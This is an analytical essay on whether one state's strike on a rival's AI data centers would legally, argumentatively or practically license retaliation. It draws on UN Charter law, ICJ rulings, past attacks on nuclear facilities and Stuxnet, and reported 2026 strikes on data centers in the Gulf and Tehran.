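# Whether Striking a Rival's AI Data Centers Would License Strikes on One's Own

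## What it means for one strike to license another

The most capable AI systems come from a small number of very large data centers, most of them in the United States and China. As these sites have become more important economically and militarily, some strategists have proposed that states prepare to bomb or sabotage a rival's data centers if the rival comes close to building an AI that would dominate everyone else. Data centers have already been attacked in the Gulf, where Iran hit commercial sites in 2026. Any state considering such a strike has to take into account that it probably owns data centers too.

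Suppose state A destroys the largest training cluster in state B, a site full of chips where B's leading company was building its next AI model. A's government says the model would have given B a decisive and dangerous advantage. B's government now considers destroying A's largest cluster. Does the first strike license the second?

The word "license" can mean three things here. A's strike licenses B's in law if it gives B a legal right that B did not have before. It licenses B's as a matter of justification if it gives B an argument that A can no longer easily reject, whether or not the law accepts it. By striking, A has claimed that a training cluster can be dangerous enough to bomb, and B can now make the same case about A's cluster. The argument is only as strong as the likeness between the two cases, and A may still be able to answer that B had refused inspections or broken an agreement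 that A kept. A's strike licenses B's in practice if it leaves B with less to lose by striking back or more reason to do it, whatever the law. B no longer has a comparable cluster to lose, and may see destroying A's as the quickest way to restore parity. But A has also shown that it is able and willing to use force, which might deter B.

These answers can differ. If B waits six months after A's strike, sees no sign of another attack and then bombs A's cluster in retaliation, it acts illegally, but A will struggle to object on principle. A small state under continuing attack from a great power has a clear legal right to strike back but may never dare to use it.

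### AI compute and why it sits in few places

AI compute consists of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Training a model takes a very large number of chips working together for weeks or months on what is effectively one long calculation. Once the model is finished, a company can run copies of it at many sites to answer users, so losing a training cluster delays the next model while copies of existing models elsewhere keep working. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College put the largest training clusters at more than 100,000 chips and expect a single training run to need up to a gigawatt of power soon, enough for a city. A conventional data center might draw twenty megawatts. The world has more than ten thousand data centers, but very few places can supply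 power on the larger scale, and a site that costs billions of dollars and depends on its own power lines and cooling cannot be moved. Fabs, the factories that make the chips, are similarly scarce and hard to move. They need clean rooms and extremely precise machines that take years to install, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

### When a state may use force

The law on resorting to force starts from Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945, which bars every member from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile fired at a data center inside B plainly falls under that ban. The Charter leaves two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force when it finds a threat to the peace, and under Article 51 a state keeps its right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the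 Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Council.

The Council is unlikely to settle much between great powers. Each of its five permanent members holds a veto, and although a party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, it need not abstain from decisions about force. If A were the United States or China, it could block any Council measure against itself. B's right of self-defense would then continue with no Council decision to end it.

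Whether one strike licenses another therefore depends on what counts as an armed attack. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming rebels, mining Nicaraguan ports and attacking oil installations, and the United States argued that it was defending El Salvador. The Court treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, and used the "scale and effects" of an operation to distinguish an armed attack from a mere frontier incident. It added that self-defense must be necessary and proportionate, and that an ally may join in only if the victim declares itself attacked and asks for help.

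The bombing of a country's largest training cluster would very likely pass this test, but quiet sabotage might not. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American specialists in the law of cyber operations, considered operations against Chinese AI development in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They concluded that the vast majority of cyber operations probably fall below the threshold of a use of force, and so also below the higher threshold of an armed attack. Even the status of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is disputed. Many lawyers regard it as a use of force, but no state has ever formally called it one. If A ruins B's training run with corrupted data instead of missiles, B may suffer a comparable setback and still have no right to respond with bombs. In its 1986 judgment, the Court ruled out a collective armed response to acts short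 of an armed attack, but declined to decide how the direct victim may respond to them.

A's own strike has to meet the same rules, and timing makes that difficult. Lawyers distinguish a pre-emptive strike, meant to stop an attack believed to be imminent, from a preventive strike, meant to stop a danger expected later. In 2004 a high-level United Nations panel accepted the first kind under long-established law, provided that no other means would deflect the attack and that the response is proportionate. It rejected the second kind unless the Security Council authorizes it. The panel reasoned that a danger that is not imminent leaves time, by definition, for persuasion, negotiation and deterrence. It also held that "allowing one to so act is to allow all," and that a world full of perceived threats could not survive a general right to strike at them. It reached this view after taking seriously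 the argument that some threats are so terrible that waiting for them to become imminent is reckless, and that acting early may do less harm, for instance by destroying a reactor before it holds radioactive fuel.

The line between the two kinds of strike is less firm than this suggests. The Court expressed no view in 1986 on imminent attacks, because neither party had raised the issue. Some lawyers now ask whether the defender has reached its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack itself is some way off. A could try to meet that test by arguing that no strike will help once B's model exists. It would still have to show that an armed attack would follow, and Corn and Jensen think AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify as one.

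### Self-defense and reprisal

If A's strike was preventive and therefore unlawful, B has a right of self-defense, but that right is narrower than a right to retaliate. The UN General Assembly's declaration on friendly relations among states, in *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), gives states "a duty to refrain from acts of reprisal involving the use of force." An armed reprisal punishes a past wrong, while self-defense stops an attack that is still going on or about to resume. The same strike by B could be either, depending on what B needs to prevent at the time.

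The closest precedent is the Oil Platforms case, described in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003). In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian offshore oil platforms. In April 1988 an American warship struck a mine, and four days later the Navy destroyed two more platform complexes in a larger operation that also sank Iranian warships. Iran ran the platforms as a business. The United States reported both actions to the Security Council as self-defense.

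The Court rejected the plea at nearly every step. The United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine. Nor was the Court satisfied that hitting oil platforms was necessary to respond to either incident, and it found too little evidence that the platforms served a military purpose. It also held the 1988 strikes disproportionate to the mining of a single ship that had not sunk and had lost no one. (Iran won no compensation, because the treaty on which it had sued protected only trade between the two countries, and the platforms were supplying none at the time.)

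B could probably prove who bombed its cluster, which the United States could not do for the tanker, but it would also have to explain how destroying A's cluster helps stop A's attacks. B has a case if A's armed forces use the site to plan their strikes. But if a company was training a commercial model there, B's position is roughly that of the United States when it attacked the platforms. According to a Just Security analysis of the 2026 war with Iran, self-defense permits force only against the source of an armed attack, and the source of A's attack is more naturally an air base or a missile unit. B's new right to use force therefore covers a strike in kind on A's cluster less well than a strike on those military targets.

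B's case is stronger if A threatens to strike again. If A announces that it will destroy whatever B rebuilds, B can argue that the attack is continuing and that its own strike helps to end it. A wider war would strengthen B's case further, because the question would become whether B's whole campaign was necessary and proportionate. A government that wants to hit back will usually be able to make some argument of this kind, and no court is likely to rule on it for years; the Oil Platforms judgment came more than fifteen years after the first attack in that case.

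### What the victim gains

An unlawful first strike by A thus gives B a right of self-defense against A, and other states may use force to help defend B if B asks them to. But it gives no state a right to copy A. If C then bombs a cluster in D because it fears D's next model, C breaks the law exactly as A did. B also gains no general right to strike preventively, whether at A later or at anyone else. If A had instead been acting in genuine self-defense, B would have no right to use force against A in self-defense.

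The war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, is an example of this rule. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* found that an attack on that scale undoubtedly triggered Iran's right of self-defense, which Iran formally invoked. According to Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026), Iran's immediate response against Israeli military installations and American forces initially fell within Article 51, while the justification offered for the original attack required a doctrine of preventive self-defense that the Charter has never allowed. But many of Iran's strikes in Israel appeared to target civilians or to be indiscriminate, and the Just Security analysis concluded that these were not self-defense. It also concluded that the first attackers could not claim self-defense against Iran's unlawful strikes, because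 force in self-defense must be necessary, and a state that can end the danger by stopping its own unlawful attack does not need it. By the same reasoning, A could not bomb B's remaining AI clusters and call it defense against B's retaliation.

A second body of law, international humanitarian law, governs how states fight. It applies equally to A and B, regardless of who started the fighting. The International Court of Justice treated the two bodies of law separately in 1986, when it found that laying mines in another state's waters in peacetime was unlawful in itself and that failing to warn shipping about them also breached humanitarian principles. B's right to defend itself therefore does not determine which targets it may hit. B may attack a data center only if the site is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite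 military advantage. The same test applies to A, whose target could be lawful even if A had no right to attack.

### How a contested strike can change the rules

The rules on force exist both in the Charter and in customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do. Practice creates custom only when states act, or react to others, in the belief that the law requires or allows the conduct, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A's strike could therefore give every state a right that none had before, if other governments came to regard it as lawful.

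The International Court of Justice explained when that happens in two paragraphs of its 1986 judgment. In paragraph 186, it held that a rule survives violations as long as states generally treat them as violations. If a state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception already in the rule, its defense serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defense fails. Under paragraph 207, however, a state that relies on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" might help change the law if other states share its view in principle. That paragraph concerns intervention in another state's affairs, but the reasoning applies to the use of force too. The Court also required the state to make a legal claim. American officials had given political reasons for acting against other governments, such as those governments' ideology or level of armaments, and the Court treated these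 as statements of policy rather than legal claims.

A's wording therefore matters a good deal. If A reports to the Security Council that B was about to launch an attack with the help of its new model, A is invoking an existing exception, and the dispute is about facts. If A declares that any state may destroy a project approaching superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, it is proposing a new exception. If other governments agree, A will have helped create a rule that also applies to its own clusters.

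So far states have preferred to invoke the old exceptions. Israel and the United States each wrote to the United Nations after the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and their letters relied on anticipatory and collective self-defense, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). By the reasoning of paragraph 186, invoking an existing exception confirms the ban on force. But a state can also stretch an old exception to cover something new. If enough governments accept that a danger years away is "imminent", the content of the rule changes even though its wording doesn't. A writer for Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, worried about this in 2025 because the United States, Australia, Germany and France had explicitly or implicitly backed Israel's self-defense without clarifying the legal basis.

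Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) described a broad consensus among international lawyers that the 2026 attack was illegal, but mild or even supportive responses from many governments. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, while China and Russia condemned it. Germany's chancellor said that classifying the events under international law would have relatively little effect. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the norms but said that this had to be weighed against reality. A statement like the Belgian one hardly supports a new legal right, since the minister admitted the breach. This attitude, which the article calls "illegal but legitimate", probably leaves customary international law largely unchanged.

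Excusing an illegal strike because the cause was good does affect the other two senses of license. A government that does so is in a weaker position to object when a rival strikes illegally for a cause the rival thinks good, and the rival can expect less diplomatic backlash. In a 1949 ruling that it quoted again in 1986, the International Court of Justice warned that a right of intervention "would be reserved for the most powerful States". The 2004 panel feared that everyone would claim a right to strike early, while the Court warned that only the strong could use one. For AI data centers, both concerns apply to largely the same states, because those with the largest clusters to lose are also among those best able to reach someone else's.

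## What followed attacks on nuclear programs

The closest historical parallel to a strike on AI compute is the series of attacks that states have made on one another's nuclear facilities since the Second World War. Reactors and enrichment plants are expensive, immobile, and usable for civilian or military ends. Attackers usually fear what a site will produce in a few years, not what it does today. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, beginning with Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, draw on the Iranian case.

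Iran, Iraq and Israel are the most informative examples, because each attacked a rival's nuclear site and was later attacked at or near its own. That order of events doesn't show that one attack led to the next.

### Two raids on Osirak

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1976 and was still building it near Baghdad when it invaded Iran on September 22, 1980. Eight days later, Iranian jets bombed the site. A CIA report from the next day, published by the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted (2012), found that "only secondary buildings were hit," though about 400 French specialists left Iraq because of the raid. Iran was already fighting off an invasion, so it could claim self-defense without relying on a theory about what the reactor might one day produce.

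On June 7, 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor with eight F-16s that the United States had supplied, as USC Dornsife recounts. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Five days later Israel's representative, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that his country had exercised its right of self-defense under Article 51. He argued that Iraq had rejected every armistice with Israel since 1948 and had insisted on weapons-grade fuel for a reactor that would help give it a nuclear weapon by the mid-1980s. He also said that diplomacy had failed, that the reactor would have started up within weeks, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

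Blum was making an early version of the "last chance" argument. He said the reactor was weeks from starting, but a weapon was years away and any attack with it would have come later still. That makes the raid preventive, even though Israel described the threat as imminent. A state that wanted to bomb a training cluster could use most of the same reasoning, replacing the start of the reactor with the completion of the model.

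The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter. UN Security Council voting records show that all fifteen members voted in favor, including the United States. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had found nothing wrong. Israel had stayed out of the treaty, and the Council called on it to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. An attacker can't easily argue that its rival's site was dangerous and its own is not if only the rival has let inspectors in.

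Besides condemnation, Iraq's foreign minister asked for mandatory sanctions and an end to American military aid to Israel, and he cited evidence that Israel already had the bomb. In its resolution, the Council offered Iraq "appropriate redress" for the damage but did not impose sanctions or endorse a counterstrike. Because Israel had appealed to an existing exception and the Council had unanimously rejected the appeal, the episode, if anything, strengthened the legal ban on preventive force.

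Israel's position was weaker when it came to justifying its strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Ireland's delegate told the UN Security Council that he found it "deeply worrying" that Israel claimed a right to act the same way in future. According to Iraq, Prime Minister Menachem Begin had publicly promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. If a hostile state's reactor is a mortal danger before it has produced a weapon, Israel's nuclear center at Dimona was at least as good a target for Iraq as Osirak had been for Israel.

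Iraq did not attack Dimona after Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981, when it was already fighting a large war with Iran. Libya wanted to hit Dimona in retaliation and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but according to Fuhrmann neither showed much interest. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona a decade later, during the 1991 Gulf War, and missed by a wide margin. A BBC report from that February quoted Iraq's description of the reactor as "dedicated to war purposes," which resembles what Israel had said about Osirak. But American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in the same war, and Iraq had other reasons to fire at Israel, so it's hard to say how much the 1981 raid contributed.

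### Iraq's attacks on Bushehr

On March 24, 1984, Iraq bombed the nuclear power plant that West German companies were helping Iran build at Bushehr. Iraq attacked the plant several more times before the Iran-Iraq War ended in 1988, and one raid in 1987 killed a West German nuclear official. Iran backed an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations, but Iraq continued its attacks.

By then each government had reversed its position. Iran had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1980 and now wanted protection for its own. Iraq had asked the world to punish Israel for bombing a civilian reactor under international inspection, and three years later it was bombing a civilian power plant. Neither could easily object to the other's conduct on principle.

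There is little evidence that Iraq bombed Bushehr in retaliation for Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak, although the dates alone might suggest it. Three and a half years separate the two attacks, and Fuhrmann describes the raids on Bushehr as part of a broader Iraqi campaign against economic and industrial targets. The war seems to have given Iraq enough reason to bomb the plant, and it would probably have done so even if Iran had never attacked Osirak. By attacking Osirak first, however, Iran lost its standing to complain.

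Other governments' reactions also changed over time. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al Kibar. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request that the United States bomb it, because he thought that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback." Hardly any leader condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. A government that wants to hide what it was building has little reason to cite the attack as a justification for a similar strike of its own.

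### Natanz and Dimona

On June 13, 2025, Israel used about 200 aircraft to attack some 100 targets in Iran, Fortune (2025) reported. One was Natanz, Iran's main site for enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for a power plant or material for a bomb. American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Both attackers claimed self-defense, and several Western governments backed Israel. In a letter to the Security Council, Iran called the killing of its officials and scientists "state terrorism" and affirmed its own right to self-defense. The Council had condemned the attack on Osirak in Resolution 487, but it passed no similar resolution this time. The United States had voted for Resolution 487, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers and held a veto.

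The second attack on Iran began on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan objected to the allied response as much as to the strikes. Australia's prime minister had supported the strikes as a way of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon, while France, Germany and Britain called on Iran to negotiate and avoided the question of legality. Khachatryan thinks these responses help legitimize the idea that a state may attack based on its own assessment of what another might later be able to do. He wrote that this idea has "no limiting principle" and that China, Russia and India are watching.

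His argument about justification applies fairly directly to AI. A government that has accepted anticipated capability as a reason to bomb enrichment plants will find it harder to explain why the same reason doesn't cover data centers. It can still point out that inspectors can measure how far a stock of uranium is from weapons grade, while there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to conferring dominance. That difference makes the first strike on a data center harder to justify, but a retaliating state could say that its rival had waived the objection by striking first.

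Iran's clearest reply in kind came on March 21, 2026, hours after a strike on Natanz. Israel denied responsibility for that strike, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Iranian missiles hit Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near Israel's nuclear research center. At least 64 people were taken to hospital, according to *Israel says ‘war is not close to ending’* (Magdy, Lidman and Lawless, 2026). The IAEA had no reports of damage to the center, which is about 20 kilometers from Dimona. It is unclear whether Iran aimed at the center and missed or meant to show that it could reach the area.

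Iran's own statements, as well as the timing, link the two attacks. Middle East Eye's *Iran attacks Israel's Dimona nuclear site in retaliation, dozens wounded* reported that Iranian state television called the missile strike a "response" to Natanz. Al-Monitor (2026) also reported that Iran described the targeting of Dimona as retaliation, though the same wave of attacks targeted other towns in southern Israel and military sites in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Iran chose a target that matched the one it had lost, and it did not wait to establish who had struck Natanz, the step at which the American case first failed in the Oil Platforms judgment.

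Iran seems not to have attacked Dimona in June 2025. Magdy and colleagues described the March attack as the first time that anyone had targeted the Israeli center "in the fighting," although the phrase may refer only to the 2026 war. If Iran did leave Dimona alone in 2025, it did not reply in kind to the first attack on Natanz and did so only in the fourth week of a second war.

Iran had a right of self-defense after the February attack. But "retaliation" describes armed reprisal rather than self-defense, and missiles that wreck apartment buildings in Arad do not obviously help stop air raids on Iran.

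Neither side's attacks deterred the other. On March 27 Israel struck a heavy-water complex at Arak and a uranium-processing plant at Ardakan, and this time it claimed responsibility. Its defense minister justified a wider campaign by pointing to Iran's continuing missile fire. The aerospace commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards answered that "the equation will no longer be 'an eye for an eye,'" according to *Israel strikes Iran’s nuclear facilities as Tehran vows retaliation* (Gambrell and Rising, 2026). He told employees of companies tied to the United States and Israel to leave their workplaces, so within a week of the attack on Dimona, Iran was threatening commercial targets in response to strikes on nuclear sites.

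### What research on these strikes has found

Case histories like these are easy to cherry-pick. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tried to avoid that by collecting every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found this was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure.

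In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation generally deterred attackers. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept both. If the same holds for AI, a government convinced that a rival's next model threatened its survival might bomb the rival's cluster even if it expected to lose its own.

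I would not lean on that too heavily.

The data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, few of which could have done the attacker much harm, so they offer little evidence of how a government behaves when severe retaliation is likely. In some of Fuhrmann's own case histories, the expected military consequences did influence the decision. American officials decided against bombing Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994 partly because they thought those consequences would be too severe.

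An attacked state that cannot strike back can still rebuild. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the 1981 raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons program, and ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The Arms Control Association quotes her description of the Iraqi effort before the raid as "directionless and disorganized." The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), said the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

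Those figures don't show how much of the growth the raid caused. Iraq spent most of the 1980s at war with a larger neighbor and might have wanted a bomb anyway. Fuhrmann thinks there is evidence that past strikes delayed the programs they hit. The two views are compatible if a strike delays a program and also makes the government more determined to pursue it.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for International Security, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the result depends on how advanced the victim is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up because starting again looks too expensive. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has more reason to finish. She offered this as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly. If it applies to AI, China and the United States both count as advanced, since either would still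 have its engineers, existing models and other data centers after losing its largest cluster. Rebuilding secretly would be harder than it was for Iraq, because a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide.

### Stuxnet and Iran's cyberattacks

Cyber sabotage raises the same questions, but responsibility is less certain. No government admitted to releasing Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, so none claimed it was legal. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) cites New York Times reporting that the United States and Israel released it jointly. But Alan Woodward, a British cybersecurity specialist, told PRI (2015) that "we still don't really know who launched Stuxnet."

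According to the same New York Times reporting, President Barack Obama worried that any American acknowledgment of cyberweapons could help other states, terrorists or hackers "justify their own attacks." Keeping an attack secret avoids setting a public precedent that others could cite. But the victim can still work out who probably did it, and doesn't need a precedent to retaliate.

The best evidence on what Iran did next is *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a leaked briefing that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, prepared for its director in April 2013. One of the two sets of attacks it covers began in August 2012, when Iran started flooding the websites of American banks with traffic to knock them offline. According to the briefing, intercepted communications indicate that these attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector"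 and that senior Iranian officials knew of them. This is evidence of motive, which the timing alone could not provide, but it doesn't show that Iran was imitating the attacks on its nuclear program, because flooding a bank's website has almost nothing in common with making centrifuges destroy themselves.

The other attack, also in August 2012, destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It closely resembled a cyberattack on Iran's own oil industry four months earlier, in April. The NSA noted the similarity and, in this case, did see imitation, writing that Iran had "demonstrated a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others." The passage refers to the April attack and never mentions Stuxnet by name, though accounts of the document often connect this lesson to Stuxnet.

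Iran's responsibility for the Aramco attack is disputed. *NSA Acknowledges What We All Feared* (2015) reports that a group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility, and that researchers at the security company Kaspersky thought independent activists were more likely culprits than Iranian state developers because the code was unsophisticated and contained errors. The NSA's attribution deserves more weight because the agency had access to intercepts that Kaspersky lacked, but the briefing does not set out the evidence for it.

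The exchange had not deterred Iran as of 2013. The NSA expected the bank attacks to continue because Iran regarded them as successful. American officials apparently also thought cyberattacks were worthwhile. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary quotes the foreign policy writer David Rothkopf's view that they found cyberweapons so cheap that "we can't afford not to use them." Iran also retaliated against targets quite unlike the nuclear program that had been attacked. A state whose AI training run was sabotaged might do the same and attack whichever of its rival's companies were easiest to reach.

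### Victims that can answer in kind

The nuclear parallel is weakest on the victim's ability to retaliate in kind, which matters most for the United States and China. Most of the attackers in these cases faced a weaker state that lacked this ability. Libya had to ask others for help even to attempt a raid on Dimona, and Syria did not try. Iran could hit the towns around Dimona with missiles in 2026, but it could not match an air campaign that hit Natanz, Arak and Ardakan within a week. Iraq's program in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 also each depended on a single site. China and the United States each have several large clusters, as well as the missiles and cyber forces to attack the other's, so a single strike would leave the victim with a working AI industry and able to retaliate.

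Both also have nuclear weapons. American officials in the 1950s discussed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969, but neither government carried out the strikes.

India and Pakistan could each threaten the other's nuclear sites, which makes them a closer parallel to today's AI rivals. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered hitting Indian nuclear installations during a crisis in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian attack might well have led to war. The two countries later pledged not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Their restraint fits the idea that a victim's ability to retaliate in kind deters a first strike, but it isn't clear evidence for it, because Indian officials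 also feared that "the international community would condemn us."

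## Strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Tehran in 2026

Both sides hit data centers in the 2026 war with Iran, which provides some evidence of what such attacks lead to. Within six weeks of the first American and Israeli attacks on February 28, Iranian drones had damaged Amazon data centers in two Gulf states, and air strikes had wrecked computing facilities at a bank and a university in Tehran. Iran said in July that it had attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain again.

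### The first strikes on Amazon

On March 1, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, announced that "objects" had hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. A day later, AWS blamed drones and reported direct hits on two facilities in the UAE and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that came down nearby, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Accounts differ on whether all the strikes happened on March 1 or some happened on March 2.

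The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused more damage, according to an AWS update in *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Fortune). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Fortune, 2026) reported that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. As of March 11, the UAE sites were still not working normally, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security).

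Iran probably meant to hit the sites in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defense think tank, called this "highly likely" because Iran's strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target. Iran's intent in Bahrain is harder to judge. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the site there, but AWS said the drone had struck close by, and Just Security could not tell whether it had narrowly missed the data center or hit some other target. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) expressed similar uncertainty, while UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, counted all three sites as targets. The Fars report doesn't settle the matter, because Iran had an obvious reason to present accidental damage as a success, but Iran's later attacks on AWS in Bahrain make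 the report somewhat more believable.

### Bank Sepah and the lists of targets

Early on March 11, a missile destroyed a building in Tehran that belonged to Bank Sepah, one of Iran's largest state banks. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) placed the building on Haghani Street. The Jerusalem Post identified it as the bank's data center and reported that Bank Sepah largely handles the pay of Iran's armed forces and of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it a bank branch "full of employees" in a post quoted in Shafaq News' *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank* (2026). Online banking was down that day, but an apparent cyberattack had already disrupted the bank's services on March 10, so it is unclear how much of the outage the missile caused.

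Reports agree that the U.S.-Israeli side fired the missile but differ on which country was responsible. Georgia Tech's article attributes it to "U.S. or Israeli forces," Geopolitical Monitor to both together, and the Shafaq News headline to Israel. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), says that the United States attacked one of Iran's data centers in response to Iran's strikes, but doesn't identify the data center.

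There may have been an earlier attack. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, states that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, "in response" to the strikes on Amazon. If so, the first retaliatory strike on data centers came within days. But Georgia Tech's account of attacks on Iranian data centers starts with Bank Sepah, and the March 5 date needs better support than one sentence in a legal commentary.

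On the day of the Bank Sepah strike, Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the IRGC, published a list headed "Iran's New Targets." According to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (2026), the list covered offices and data centers of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir in Israel and the Gulf. CNN counted 29 sites on what seems to be the same list. On March 31 the IRGC went further and threatened whole companies. It named 18 technology firms as legitimate targets, including the Emirati firm G42, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

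Iran acted on the threat almost immediately. By April 1 Bahrain's interior ministry had reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The ministry did not name the company, but *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that a source told the Financial Times the strike had damaged AWS. On April 2 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain, possibly referring to the same attack, and had also hit an Oracle data center in Dubai.

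The Oracle strike may not have happened, or may have been much smaller than Iran suggested. Dubai's media office called the report false, according to The Star's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026). But W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reports that a day after its first denial, the office confirmed that the authorities had responded to an incident. It also describes a video in which the IRGC threatened companies with American shareholders and showed a satellite image of Stargate UAE, a large AI campus under construction for OpenAI and its partners.

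### The strike on Sharif University

On April 6 an air strike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school. In an open letter (2026), the university's president blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. A professor told the Associated Press that it also knocked out all of the university's web services (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). No one reported any casualties.

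The strike on the university was the closest either side came to attacking a place where people build AI. The university's president said that staff at the AI center had spent two years training Persian-language models (Hearst, 2026, *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*). State media reported that the data center supported Iran's national AI platform (The New Arab, 2026, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*).

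Israeli officials reportedly said the target had links to Iran's military research. According to Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026), Israel published no detailed evidence for this, and reports suggested the intended target was AI and computing equipment used in defense research. A student who had worked at the center told Hearst it had no military connection.

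### The July attack and the lasting damage

A ceasefire agreed on June 17 collapsed the following month after Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). On July 21, the tenth day of renewed fighting, the IRGC announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. The IRGC also claimed to have hit American air defenses and radars there, according to Kamiar's *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

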